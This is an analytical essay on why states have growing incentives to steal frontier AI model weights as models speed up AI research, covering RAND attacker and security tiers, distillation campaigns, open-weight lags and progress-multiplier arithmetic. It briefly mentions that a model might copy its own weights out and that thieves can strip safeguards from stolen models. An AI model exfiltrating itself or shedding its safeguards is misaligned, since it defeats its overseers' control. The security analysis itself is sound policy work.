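# Why states have more reason to steal frontier AI models as those models learn to do AI research

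## Model weights, the states that might steal them, and AI that does AI research

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns in training. They are stored in a file, and anyone who copies it and has suitable chips can run the model. A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time, which makes its weights an obvious target for a foreign intelligence service. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts to rank the tasks of AI security. It ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets first in importance.

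A thief can use a stolen model for cyberattacks, intelligence analysis or commercial products. Some models can also help developers build the next model, so a state that steals one may speed up its own AI research. How much this adds to the incentive to steal depends on what the file of model weights contains, what else a spy could take instead, and what the most capable states can bring to an operation.

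### What the file holds and what a copy costs

A language model's weights are more or less random when training starts. The model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a stretch of text, and a training algorithm compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens and then train the model further, for instance on human judgments of its answers. The weights that result are a long list of fixed numbers, which CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes as billions of numerical parameters that represent the model's knowledge.

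Producing that list is expensive, but copying it costs almost nothing. RAND (2024), an American policy research organisation, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) put the cost of developing a leading closed model (one whose weights the developer keeps to itself) in the hundreds of millions of dollars. RAND estimated that GPT-4's weights would fill a file in the terabytes, and a hard drive that holds a few terabytes sells for a few hundred dollars. A developer whose weights are copied still has the original and loses only its exclusive hold on the model.

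According to RAND, someone who has the weights also needs the architecture and compute to run the model. The architecture is the structure into which the numbers fit. It contains much less information than the weights and is harder to keep secret, and a holder might infer it from the weights themselves. Compute means the chips and power for running the model, which RAND estimated cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, the money reportedly spent on training GPT-4 would have bought nearly 16 trillion tokens, or about 12 trillion words. The price and training cost are both old figures, and the comparison somewhat understates a thief's costs. As Bengio and colleagues describe, developers now get better results by letting models use more computing power on intermediate steps before they answer, so a hard question can take far more tokens than appear in the reply. A single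 user still needs little hardware, but a state that wants thousands of copies working at once needs a great deal.

Whoever holds a model's weights can run it without the developer's permission or servers. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, observed that users can run openly released weights on their own or rented machines, which limits anyone's ability to monitor the use. Users can also remove the safeguards that the developer trained into the model. Both points also apply to stolen weights.

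### Weights, algorithmic insights and outputs

A state that wants a frontier developer's technology can target the model's weights, the know-how used to produce them, or the answers the model gives to customers.

Algorithmic insights are the methods and design knowledge that developers use to build better models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), includes among them techniques for training a model, improving it after the main training run and running it efficiently. Such techniques can greatly reduce the hardware a developer needs. According to the study, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. That is one and a half halvings a year, or a factor of 2<sup>1.5</sup> ≈ 2.8, so a developer whose methods are a year out of date needs nearly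 three times the chips for the same result.

*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, estimates that the important insights stolen in a month would fill about one kilobyte of text, while a frontier model's weights would take up about two terabytes. (Dean describes the weights as around a million times larger, but on those figures they are two billion times larger.) The weights can stay on a few guarded servers, whereas the insights are spread across code, documents and the memories of perhaps a thousand employees.

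Weights and insights also differ in how a thief can use them. Weights give the thief a working model at once, without any research of its own. An insight can't be run, but it can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, if the thief has the compute, data and engineers to apply it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique of training a model on people's ratings of its answers. A rival who obtained it before publication would have had no new model to deploy, but would have made each later model markedly more useful. They conclude that some insights are in certain respects more valuable than any single model, because they enable a thief to build frontier AI and not just use one instance of it. The two categories overlap somewhat, since someone who has the weights can study them and recover some of the methods used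 to produce them.

A distiller needs neither a model's weights nor inside knowledge of it, and instead asks the model many questions through ordinary customer access, collects the answers and trains a different model to imitate them. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), three US agencies attributed this practice to six China-based firms in September 2026. The new model has its own weights and resembles the original only to the extent that the questions drew out the original's abilities. A developer can also cut off a distiller's access to the model, but not a thief's access to a stolen copy of the weights.

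### Grades of attacker and of defence

Attackers differ in their ability to steal model weights. RAND sorted them into five operational capacity categories, OC1 to OC5, by the resources behind a single operation. It also defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop attackers in the category with the same number.

| Attacker | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Typical actors | Matching defence |
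|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1: likely thwarts amateur attempts |
| OC2 | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2: likely thwarts most such efforts |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources | Several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3: likely thwarts them |
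| OC4 | About 100 people from various professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups, many foreign intelligence agencies | SL4: likely thwarts most standard operations |
| OC5 | About 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, for their few top priorities | SL5: one could plausibly claim that it thwarts most |

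The figures are rough equivalents, and they leave out what a state already owns. An OC4 operation can draw on vast infrastructure and on state resources such as legal cover. An OC5 operation can also use infrastructure and access that the state has built up over decades. RAND points out that such a state develops tools once and uses them many times, so one more operation costs it much less than it would cost a newcomer.

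OC4 and OC5 are the grades that matter for espionage between states. The maximum budget is a hundred times larger at OC5 than at OC4, and the maximum staff is ten times larger. RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. That is plausible, given press reports it cites that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. A leading state can therefore afford OC4 operations against almost any target, but each OC5 operation displaces some other top priority.

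The wording for SL5 is weaker than for the levels below it. RAND judged in 2024 that no developer could yet reach SL5 and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. The 32 experts RAND interviewed largely agreed about the lower levels but disagreed about the higher ones. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later drew up a parallel set of five levels for insights, which a developer may need to protect to a different standard than its weights.

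### The public record

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of a closed model's weights as of December 2025. But RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. Neither leak is known to have been an act of espionage.

No confirmed theft of frontier weights appears to have become public between then and late 2026. The nearest case is a pair of breaches in October 2026 at Fireworks AI, an American company that provides infrastructure for running AI models and has more than 10,000 customers. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports, based on the company's notice, that the intruders took billing information, datasets and other AI-related data, and that a well-known criminal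 group with financial motives was behind the earlier breach. *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (UNN, 2026), which relays Bloomberg, adds that the intruders in some cases reached partially created AI models, which may have included weights. But Fireworks is not a frontier developer, and neither account blames a state.

The absence of any public report of such a theft is less reassuring than it looks, because a theft could go undetected, or a company or government could choose not to disclose it. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and most intrusions by sophisticated groups go on for years before anyone discovers them. Suppose, for illustration, that an observer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that some state has stolen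 frontier weights. If nine in ten such thefts became public, the absence of any report should lower that estimate to about 4 per cent, but if only one in five did, it should lower it only to about 26 per cent. The experts' testimony fits the second assumption much better, but it concerns attacks in general and doesn't show that anyone has stolen a frontier model.

### AI that does AI research

AI research is mostly a cycle of experiments. A researcher thinks of a better way to train a model, writes code to test it, runs the test on a cluster of chips, and uses the results to decide what to try next. AI research automation means that AI systems take over one step of this cycle, usually the coding, or eventually all of them. A research-capable model is one that measurably speeds up AI research for whoever runs it.

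The usual measure of the speed-up is the progress multiplier, the number of months of unaided research progress a developer makes in one month with its AI's help. At a multiplier of 1.5, a developer makes eighteen months' worth of progress in a year. A multiplier of 1 means the AI makes no difference.

The multiplier measures how much faster research progresses, not how much of the work the AI does. Suppose a team spends half its time writing code and half waiting for experiments, and a model makes the coding ten times faster. A week's progress now takes 0.05 weeks of coding and 0.5 weeks of waiting, so the multiplier is 1/0.55, or about 1.8. Even instantaneous coding would only raise it to 2. Real teams overlap the two activities, which complicates the arithmetic, but the example shows why neither the share of code an AI writes nor a measured speed-up on a single task translates directly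 into a multiplier.

Dean expected American developers to tighten their security once their models sped up research appreciably, reasoning that a lead in research speed can compound, since faster research produces a better model, which speeds up research again. This is only one forecaster's scenario, but it weakens the distinction between stealing weights and stealing insights. Stolen weights let the thief use frontier AI and stolen insights help it build frontier AI, but the weights of a model that can do research help it do both.

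It is unclear how much a model's ability to do AI research should matter to an intelligence service. It may only make the weights more valuable, as greater skill at cyberattacks or chip design would, and move them up a list of targets they were already on. Or it may make them a different kind of target. A stolen model that merely does useful work loses its value as newer models overtake it, but one that speeds up research might change how fast the thief advances from then on. A state that expected a rival's lead to compound might see no substitute for the theft and no reason to wait. Frontier weights would then belong among the handful of targets for which a state will spend up to a billion dollars and years of effort.

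## What stolen weights are worth when the model cannot speed up research

Suppose a frontier model is good at coding, analysis and cyber operations but does nothing to speed up AI research. A state that steals the weights still gains something, and that gain is the baseline for judging how much research ability adds to their value. Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?* lists reasons an attacker might have. The post is short and, by his own account, hastily written, but it is useful here because he doubts several of those reasons.

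### Reasons to steal an ordinary model

The most obvious reason to steal the weights, which Banerjee doesn't discuss, is to save the cost of training. That cost is still rising, and CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, cites a projection that single training runs will pass $1 billion by 2027. But a theft saves that money only if the state would otherwise have spent it. A country with no frontier developer would not have spent it, and a country with one will keep training models anyway because the stolen model will soon be out of date. Most of the compute that AI developers pay for also goes to experiments rather than final training runs, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from a research group that tracks AI progress. A thief skips the experiments behind the stolen model but still has to run its own to build a successor.

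Banerjee doubts that a state could make money by selling access to a stolen model. His example is Russia, which lacks the chips and the scale to match OpenAI's prices. A thief with an unreleased model might briefly have the better product, but Banerjee expects the victim to release its own best model and win the customers back. A public service would also expose the theft. A developer can train its model to give a telltale response to a secret phrase, then try the phrase on a rival service it suspects.

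He has similar doubts about reselling the weights to another government. He supposes a buyer might pay $100 million or more, but only countries racing to build the most advanced AI would be interested. Such a buyer could not profitably sell access either, would learn little from the weights about building the next model, and could download a model only a few months older for free. The price should also fall after the first sale, because every buyer gets a perfect copy and can resell it.

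Stolen weights might also contain some of the developer's know-how. Banerjee thinks they reveal little beyond the architecture unless the developer trained the model on internal documents. A thief could then prompt the model for what those documents contain. A commenter on his post doubted that frontier models learn their developers' methods this way.

Removing the safeguards is a better reason to steal a model. An unrestricted model can help with mass surveillance, weapons development or cyberattacks. But a state can already get most of this for free. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) tested two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on cyberattack tasks and found that safeguards hardly hindered the testers. So a state that wants an unrestricted model for cyber operations can download one, and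 stealing a frontier model adds only the difference in ability, though that difference still matters. CAISI, the US government's centre for evaluating AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

A thief might also want a model before its developer releases it. Banerjee thinks this has decent value if the model greatly speeds up research, and probably less if it doesn't. An ordinary model is worth stealing early only for what a state can do with it in the weeks or months before it could buy access or find something as good elsewhere. His remaining reasons for theft, that activists might publish the weights out of conviction or that a model might copy itself out, don't apply to a state. He thinks governments would be unlikely to publish a stolen model because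 admitting the theft would hurt them diplomatically.

### Paid access, free models and obsolescence

Anyone who can buy access to a model can use it without stealing it. American developers restrict access from China, but a grey market of resellers gets around the restrictions, and an intelligence service could presumably buy from them too. But a customer can't buy control of the model. CNAS points out that a developer serving a model through its own interface can see what a customer asks, which account is asking and where the request comes from. An intelligence service would not want to show an American company which networks or people interest it, and the company could cut off its account at any time.

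An open-weight model solves the privacy problem because the agency can run it on its own machines, but it is less capable than frontier models. The gap is usually measured as a lag, the time a follower needs to reach the leader's current capability. Epoch AI estimated this lag using an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. That date was four months earlier on average, or six months if the open-weight model's score had to be strictly higher. An earlier analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found a lag of three months.

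Later estimates are similar. Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox and an advocate of open models, estimated a lag of about 4.4 months in September 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the frontier on 3 December and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. The lag seems somewhat longer in cyber capabilities. AISI measured four months on narrow tasks and nearly seven on simulated attacks against whole networks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found in October that the best open model, GLM-5.3, matched the closed frontier's scores from six to seven months earlier.

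These numbers probably make open models look better than they are. Epoch AI itself notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise scores on the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares the two kinds of benchmark and concludes that public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. A four-month lag would then be closer to eight months.

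Most published figures look backward and measure how long ago the frontier was where the follower is now. But the value of a theft depends on the forward-looking gap, which is how long the follower will take to reach today's frontier. scaling01 draws this distinction in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* The two gaps are equal only if leader and follower advance at the same speed. Mozilla estimated that the length of task a model can complete doubles every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones. If Mozilla's 4.4-month gap is backward-looking, the frontier is 4.4/5.5 = 0.8 doublings ahead, and open models would cover that distance in 0.8 × 3.9 ≈ 3.1 months. If followers progressed more slowly than the leader, the forward-looking gap would be longer than the backward-looking one.

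Even without open-weight competition, a stolen model would lose its advantage as developers released better ones. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150.0 on Epoch AI's index when it came out in August 2025. By the following April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 158.2 and Kimi K2.6, which anyone can download, scored 151.6. A thief who copied GPT-5 on the day of its release would have had a better model than the free ones for at most eight and a half months. By then the copy would also have been about 8 points behind the frontier, the average gap Epoch AI found between open and closed models in 2026.

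Stolen models become obsolete especially fast in cyber operations. Defenders with access to the same model can find and fix the vulnerabilities that a stolen copy finds, and AISI describes the lag as the time that defenders have to prepare. The length of that lag is hard to predict after a sudden jump in ability. AISI saw some of the largest jumps in its records in April 2026, from two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and says its results do not predict whether open models will replicate them. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) recounts that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a model that rivalled the leading American ones on key benchmarks. This does not quite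 refute Amodei's estimate, since a model can match another on general benchmarks and still be well behind at cyberattacks.

### A one-off gain, worth at most the lag

This suggests that the value of an ordinary stolen model is temporary. The thief can use a frontier model a few months before it would have had an equivalent by other means, and keeps that advantage only until the equivalent arrives.

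Let *a* be the monthly value to the state, at first, of using the stolen model instead of the best substitute, and let *L* be the lag in months. The theft is then worth at most *aL*. If *a* is $20 million, an invented but not absurd figure, this ceiling is $80 million for a four-month lag and $160 million for an eight-month lag. The true value is lower because substitutes improve throughout the lag. If the advantage shrinks steadily to zero over that time, the theft is worth half the ceiling, or $40 million for the four-month lag.

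A thief who needs *d* months to get the copy working keeps only (*L* − *d*)<sup>2</sup>/*L*<sup>2</sup> of that value. If *L* is four months and *d* is one, the thief keeps 9/16 of it, or $22.5 million.

The monthly value of stolen weights depends heavily on the task. It may be close to zero for routine work. Mozilla's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, told Axios that cheaper models are fast and capable enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less. Stolen weights are worth the most on hard problems that free models can't yet solve, and to a state that wants to use the most capable model in secret. Paid access wouldn't be secret, and a free model the state could download would be less capable.

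A weakness of this account is that the effects of using a short-lived advantage can last much longer than the advantage itself. An intelligence service that used four months of superior cyber ability to break into a rival's communications might keep reading them for years, and in a war a few months could matter enormously. In such cases *a* is very large for a short time, and the theft could be well worth an expensive operation. But the gain depends on a particular opportunity, which may not exist when the state is able to steal the weights. A state that wanted to stay at the frontier by theft alone would have to steal each new model as it appeared.

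### Distillation as the cheaper route

If American accounts are right, followers have relied heavily on distillation, a cheaper way to get at frontier models than stealing their weights. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, published by the NSA, CISA and FBI on 8 September 2026, accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens over millions of exchanges with American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". This is a weaker charge than saying that Beijing ordered or paid for the campaigns.

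The agencies also contend that distillation is the core of these companies' AI development. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which are more direct evidence of effort than of results. They call DeepSeek's publicly quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of acquiring the distilled data. The advisory accuses DeepSeek of distilling models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by mid-2025, but those two came out in August and September of that year, so at least some of the dates or names must be wrong.

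Anthropic had given more precise figures in February 2026. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) reports that the company counted over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models from more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and traced them to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges. CNAS cites an outside estimate that the exchanges amounted to between 150 and 400 billion tokens. If the three companies had split these evenly, each would have received between 8 and 21 times the roughly 6.4 billion tokens of worked answers on which DeepSeek is thought to have fine-tuned its R1 model. According to the same report, when Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, a good sign that followers quickly lose interest in a model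 once a newer one is available.

China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations baseless on 9 September, according to National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique used across the industry, and accused Washington of double standards because American developers had disclosed distilling Chinese models. This response defends the practice more than it denies that the six companies engaged in it. Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026), an Associated Press report, reports that the Foreign Ministry attributed China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance", and that the Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. DeepSeek,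 Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to the Associated Press's request for comment.

How much the companies gained is uncertain. Epoch AI tentatively concludes from patchy evidence that distillation can cut the compute a developer needs severalfold, but probably not enough to make up for having a tenth of a rival's compute. According to CNAS, nobody outside the companies can settle the question, because an analyst would have to train the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, and has neither the data nor the hundreds of millions of dollars the training runs would cost.

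The campaigns suggest that the companies did not have the weights of the models they were querying, since a company with its own copy of Claude would have little need for thousands of fraudulent accounts to question it. They are weaker evidence of what the Chinese state has or wants. An intelligence service could hold a stolen copy without sharing it, and CNAS lists both industrial espionage and distillation as ways China tries to make up for its shortage of chips. Still, distillation makes stealing an ordinary model less attractive because it gives a follower much of the same capability at little cost, and Just Security observes that the companies involved have faced no meaningful legal or commercial consequences.

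### Models that developers keep to themselves

A smaller model distilled from a larger one captures less of what the original can do. DeepSeek's R1 scored 79.8 per cent on a mathematics competition, while the largest model DeepSeek distilled from it scored 72.6 per cent and the smallest 28.9 per cent. Epoch AI says that distilled models may do well on particular benchmarks but worse in general, and that broad reasoning ability usually also requires large-scale training by trial and error, which the follower has to do itself.

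More basically, a distiller needs answers to copy. If a developer uses a model only inside the company, outsiders can't distill it or buy access to it, even through a reseller. Open-weight models will also take longer to match it, if the US agencies are right that their developers rely on the outputs of American models. According to the advisory, Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. The published lags leave out such internal models. Epoch AI warns that its estimate may understate the true gap because leading developers don't always release their most capable models, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. If a developer uses a model internally for six months before releasing it, and open models catch up four months after the release, a thief who took it at the start would have it ten months before open models matched it.

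Theft saves a state more time when it has fewer other routes to the same capability. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) treats theft, distillation, access through intermediaries and foreign releases as separate routes, each with a constant chance of success per unit of time. If the routes are independent, their rates add up, and the expected wait is one divided by the total. Suppose, using invented rates, that the routes other than theft have a combined rate of three successes a year, which gives an expected wait of four months. Adding theft at a rate of one a year cuts the wait to three months, a saving of one month. Now suppose the developer keeps the model internal, and the only route left besides theft is independent development, at a rate of one a year. The expected wait without theft is then twelve months, and adding theft at the same rate as before cuts it to six.

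A developer can't create such a gap alone. If a competitor starts selling an equally good model two months later, paid access and distillation become possible again, and the thief's only remaining advantages are secrecy and control. Holding a model back also means giving up the revenue from it, so competition normally pushes developers to release. The gap is widest when one developer is well ahead of everyone else, or when all the leading developers hold back models of the same kind, for instance because they consider them too dangerous to sell. In those circumstances, developers also use their best models for internal work, which may include research on the models' successors.

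## Why the value rises when the model speeds up its holder's research

Banerjee imagines a future OpenAI model, GPT-8, that the company uses only internally and that makes its AI research five times faster. A thief could use a copy to speed up its own research fivefold, which Banerjee thinks would make it far easier for a lagging country to overtake the leader. A 2025 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, similarly called internal models, including those that power AI research, particularly valuable targets, and warned that stolen ones could bring China long-term technological parity with the United States.

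### The premises

The full argument needs four premises:

1. The model speeds up the research of whoever runs it, and not only that of the developer who trained it.
2. The thief can run it.
3. The thief could not soon get an equally good model by other means.
4. Faster research brings the next model sooner, and that model speeds up research even more.

The gain can grow over time only if the premise about the next model is true. Otherwise, a research-capable model is still worth more than an ordinary one, but the extra value is limited and fairly easy to calculate.

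It is hard to check whether the speed-up would transfer to a thief, because the measured speed-ups come from developers using their own models with their own staff, code and chips. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff told METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that AI mainly helps their researchers and does not yet drive progress by itself. Because an assistant's value depends on the people it assists, a thief's speed-up could be smaller than the developer's, or conceivably larger if its researchers are weaker and need the help more. The speed-up from a model that could do research alone would transfer more reliably, since the thief would depend less on its own staff.

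The other two premises are easier to accept. A state with suitable chips can run the model, though it would gain less if it were short of compute for experiments. Followers take about four to eight months to match released models, and they can take longer to match one that its developer keeps private.

### A better position or a faster rate

Stealing an ordinary model improves a state's position only until the state could have got an equivalent anyway. If the model can do AI research, it also speeds up the state's own research from then on, and the state keeps whatever it discovers in the meantime.

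Suppose two equally advanced states want the same model. One steals it in January and the other gets an equivalent in July. If the model doesn't help with research, the two are equally advanced again in July. If it does, the thief is still ahead, because it also has the methods and newer models that six months of faster research produced.

The size of this gain is easy to estimate if the multipliers stay constant. Let *M* be the stolen model's progress multiplier in the thief's hands, *m* the multiplier the thief already gets from its own models, and *L* the number of months until it would have had an equal model anyway. The theft then gains it

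(*M* − *m*) × *L*

months of ordinary progress, meaning progress at the speed of researchers without AI. These figures are illustrative:

| Stolen model's multiplier | Thief's own multiplier | Months until an equal model | Ordinary progress gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.0 | 6 | 3 months |
| 3.0 | 1.0 | 6 | 12 months |
| 3.0 | 2.0 | 6 | 6 months |

With a multiplier of 3, the thief makes 18 months of ordinary progress in six months. Without the theft, it would have made 6 months of progress in that time at a multiplier of 1, or 12 months at a multiplier of 2.

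The months a thief gains can be expressed as a saving in chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples every year, so a given level of capability needs a third of the compute it needed a year earlier. On that estimate, a thief who gains twelve months of ordinary progress needs a third of the chips to reach the same capability. A thief who gains six months needs 58 per cent, and one who gains three months needs 76 per cent. A state that cannot buy enough advanced chips would value this saving highly.

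The thief also loses less from a slow start than it would with an ordinary model. If it needs one month out of six to get the copy working, it loses a sixth of the research gain. With an ordinary model, it would lose about 31 per cent of the value in the same month, because the model's advantage shrinks over time.

### How the thief's own multiplier shrinks the prize

A thief that already has good research models gains less from a theft, and the table understates how much less. Every row assumes a six-month wait for an equal model, but a state with a higher multiplier would also reach that model sooner. Suppose the thief's own research must make six months of ordinary progress to produce an equal model. At a multiplier of 1 this takes six months, and stealing a model with a multiplier of 3 gains the thief (3 − 1) × 6 = 12 months of progress. At a multiplier of 2 it takes only three months,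 and the theft gains (3 − 2) × 3 = 3 months, so doubling the thief's own multiplier cuts the gain by three quarters.

A follower's multiplier also tends to trail the leader's. If equally good models help everyone equally, the follower's multiplier today is what the leader's was *L* months ago. If the leader's multiplier rises steadily by *r* a month, the difference between them is *rL*, and the theft gains *rL*<sup>2</sup> months of ordinary progress. If the multiplier rises by 1 every year (*r* = 1/12), a theft gains 1.3 months of progress when the lag is four months, 3 months when it is six, and 8.3 months when it is ten, as it might be for a model the developer keeps internal.

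On these assumptions, the extra value of stealing the leader's model depends on how fast the leader's multiplier is rising and how long the lag is, not on how high the multiplier is. If the leading models had tripled the speed of research for years, followers would already have models that did the same, and stealing a leading model would add little to their research speed. The gain is large when the multiplier has just risen sharply and followers have not caught up.

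### The scenario in AI 2027

The best-known estimate of what such a theft would be worth comes from *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month scenario of how AI might develop. In the scenario, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, is using its model Agent-1 in early 2026 to make algorithmic progress 50 per cent faster. If China stole Agent-1's weights, it could raise its own research speed "by nearly 50%".

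That figure is an assumption of the scenario, and it implies that almost the whole speed-up would transfer to the thief and that China's own models would be giving its researchers little help. The leading Chinese company in the scenario is about six months behind, so the formula gives a gain of roughly three months of ordinary progress. By January 2027, the latest version of Agent-1 can double the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress, and its successor, Agent-2, can triple it. If the lag were the same and the thief's own models still gave it no help, stealing that version of Agent-1 would gain the thief about six months, and stealing Agent-2 would gain it about twelve.

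Kokotajlo and colleagues apply the multiplier only to algorithmic progress, which they estimate is about half of AI progress. The other half comes from more compute, which a better research model does not directly supply. A multiplier of 1.5 therefore raises the overall pace by only about 25 per cent, since 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 = 1.25.

### What compounding adds

The arithmetic so far leaves out the possibility that faster research leads to a better research model. Suppose, for illustration, that every twelve months of ordinary progress adds 1 to a state's multiplier. A multiplier that starts at *M* then grows to *M*e<sup>*t*/12</sup> after *t* months. A state that starts with a stolen multiplier of 3 makes 23.4 months of progress in six months, and its multiplier rises to about 4.9. Without the theft, it would have started at 1 and made 7.8 months of progress. The theft therefore gains it 15.6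 months of progress, rather than the 12 in the table.

More importantly, the gain no longer stops when the state would have got an equal model without stealing. Without the theft, the state would get a model with a multiplier of 3 in month six. With the theft, its multiplier is already 4.9 by then, so each month it gains nearly two more months of ordinary progress than it otherwise would, and the difference keeps growing. In this case, a theft can change how fast a state advances long after the stolen model is obsolete.

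Rising difficulty and limits to what research can achieve both work against this. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models how much AI improvements speed up research, how much harder progress becomes as capability advances, and how long each improvement takes to speed up research. The rising difficulty can cancel the speedup. Kokotajlo and colleagues give an extreme example in which research runs a hundred times faster than normal. If ordinary science would have reached its limits in five to ten years, the faster research reaches them in 18 to 37 days and then stops.

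The delay before an equivalent model is available determines how many times the gain can compound. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training in July, August to September, and September to October 2026. A developer working at that pace could feed improvements back several times in six months, while a thief that takes most of that time to train a successor would do so once.

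Compounding also means that a state that doesn't steal the model falls further behind. A follower with a multiplier of 1 might start six months of ordinary progress behind a leader with a multiplier of 3. Over the next six months, the leader would make 18 months of progress and the follower only six, so the gap would grow from six months to 18. If the follower could steal the model and use it equally well, the gap would stop growing. Cunningham and colleagues warn of this kind of divergence, writing that small differences in technical skill between firms or states could turn into large differences in power. A state that fears being left behind may be motivated more by preventing this than by the absolute gain in the table.

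### Whether the speed-up is a jump or a slope

If models suddenly become able to do AI research, the leader's multiplier will be far above everyone else's and its weights will quickly become very valuable. If the leader's multiplier rises gradually, its followers' multipliers will rise too, and the weights will stay less valuable.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic's Claude models led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The figure comes from an index that rates tasks from AL0, where AI is not involved, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. A task counts towards the 26 per cent at AL4, when AI can complete most of it from a general instruction while a human supervises. More than 90 per cent of the work had reached at least AL3, where AI does large parts of a task under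 close direction, and none had reached AL5.

An index like this can rise quickly without research getting much faster. Many tasks may move from just below AL4 to just above it at about the same time, and each then counts in full. Anthropic also did the grading itself. It compiled about 15,000 tasks from internal records, had Claude investigate how staff carried them out, and had a separate Claude model assign the levels. Work can also pile up at other stages. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had become the constraint at Anthropic as Claude wrote more of the code.

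Anthropic was more cautious about the overall speed of progress. Its safety policy defines the threshold for dramatic acceleration as overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. In a stock market filing in early November, quoted in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. That was about seven weeks after it published the 26 per cent figure, and it had not yet declared a sustained doubling. Cotra, who works at METR, argues that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

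OpenAI made a comparable claim in September, announcing in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". This is a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises a more sceptical reading of OpenAI's data by Ramez Naam, a technology writer who doubts that AI progress is about to accelerate out of control. Naam thinks AI can still automate only short pieces of the research process.

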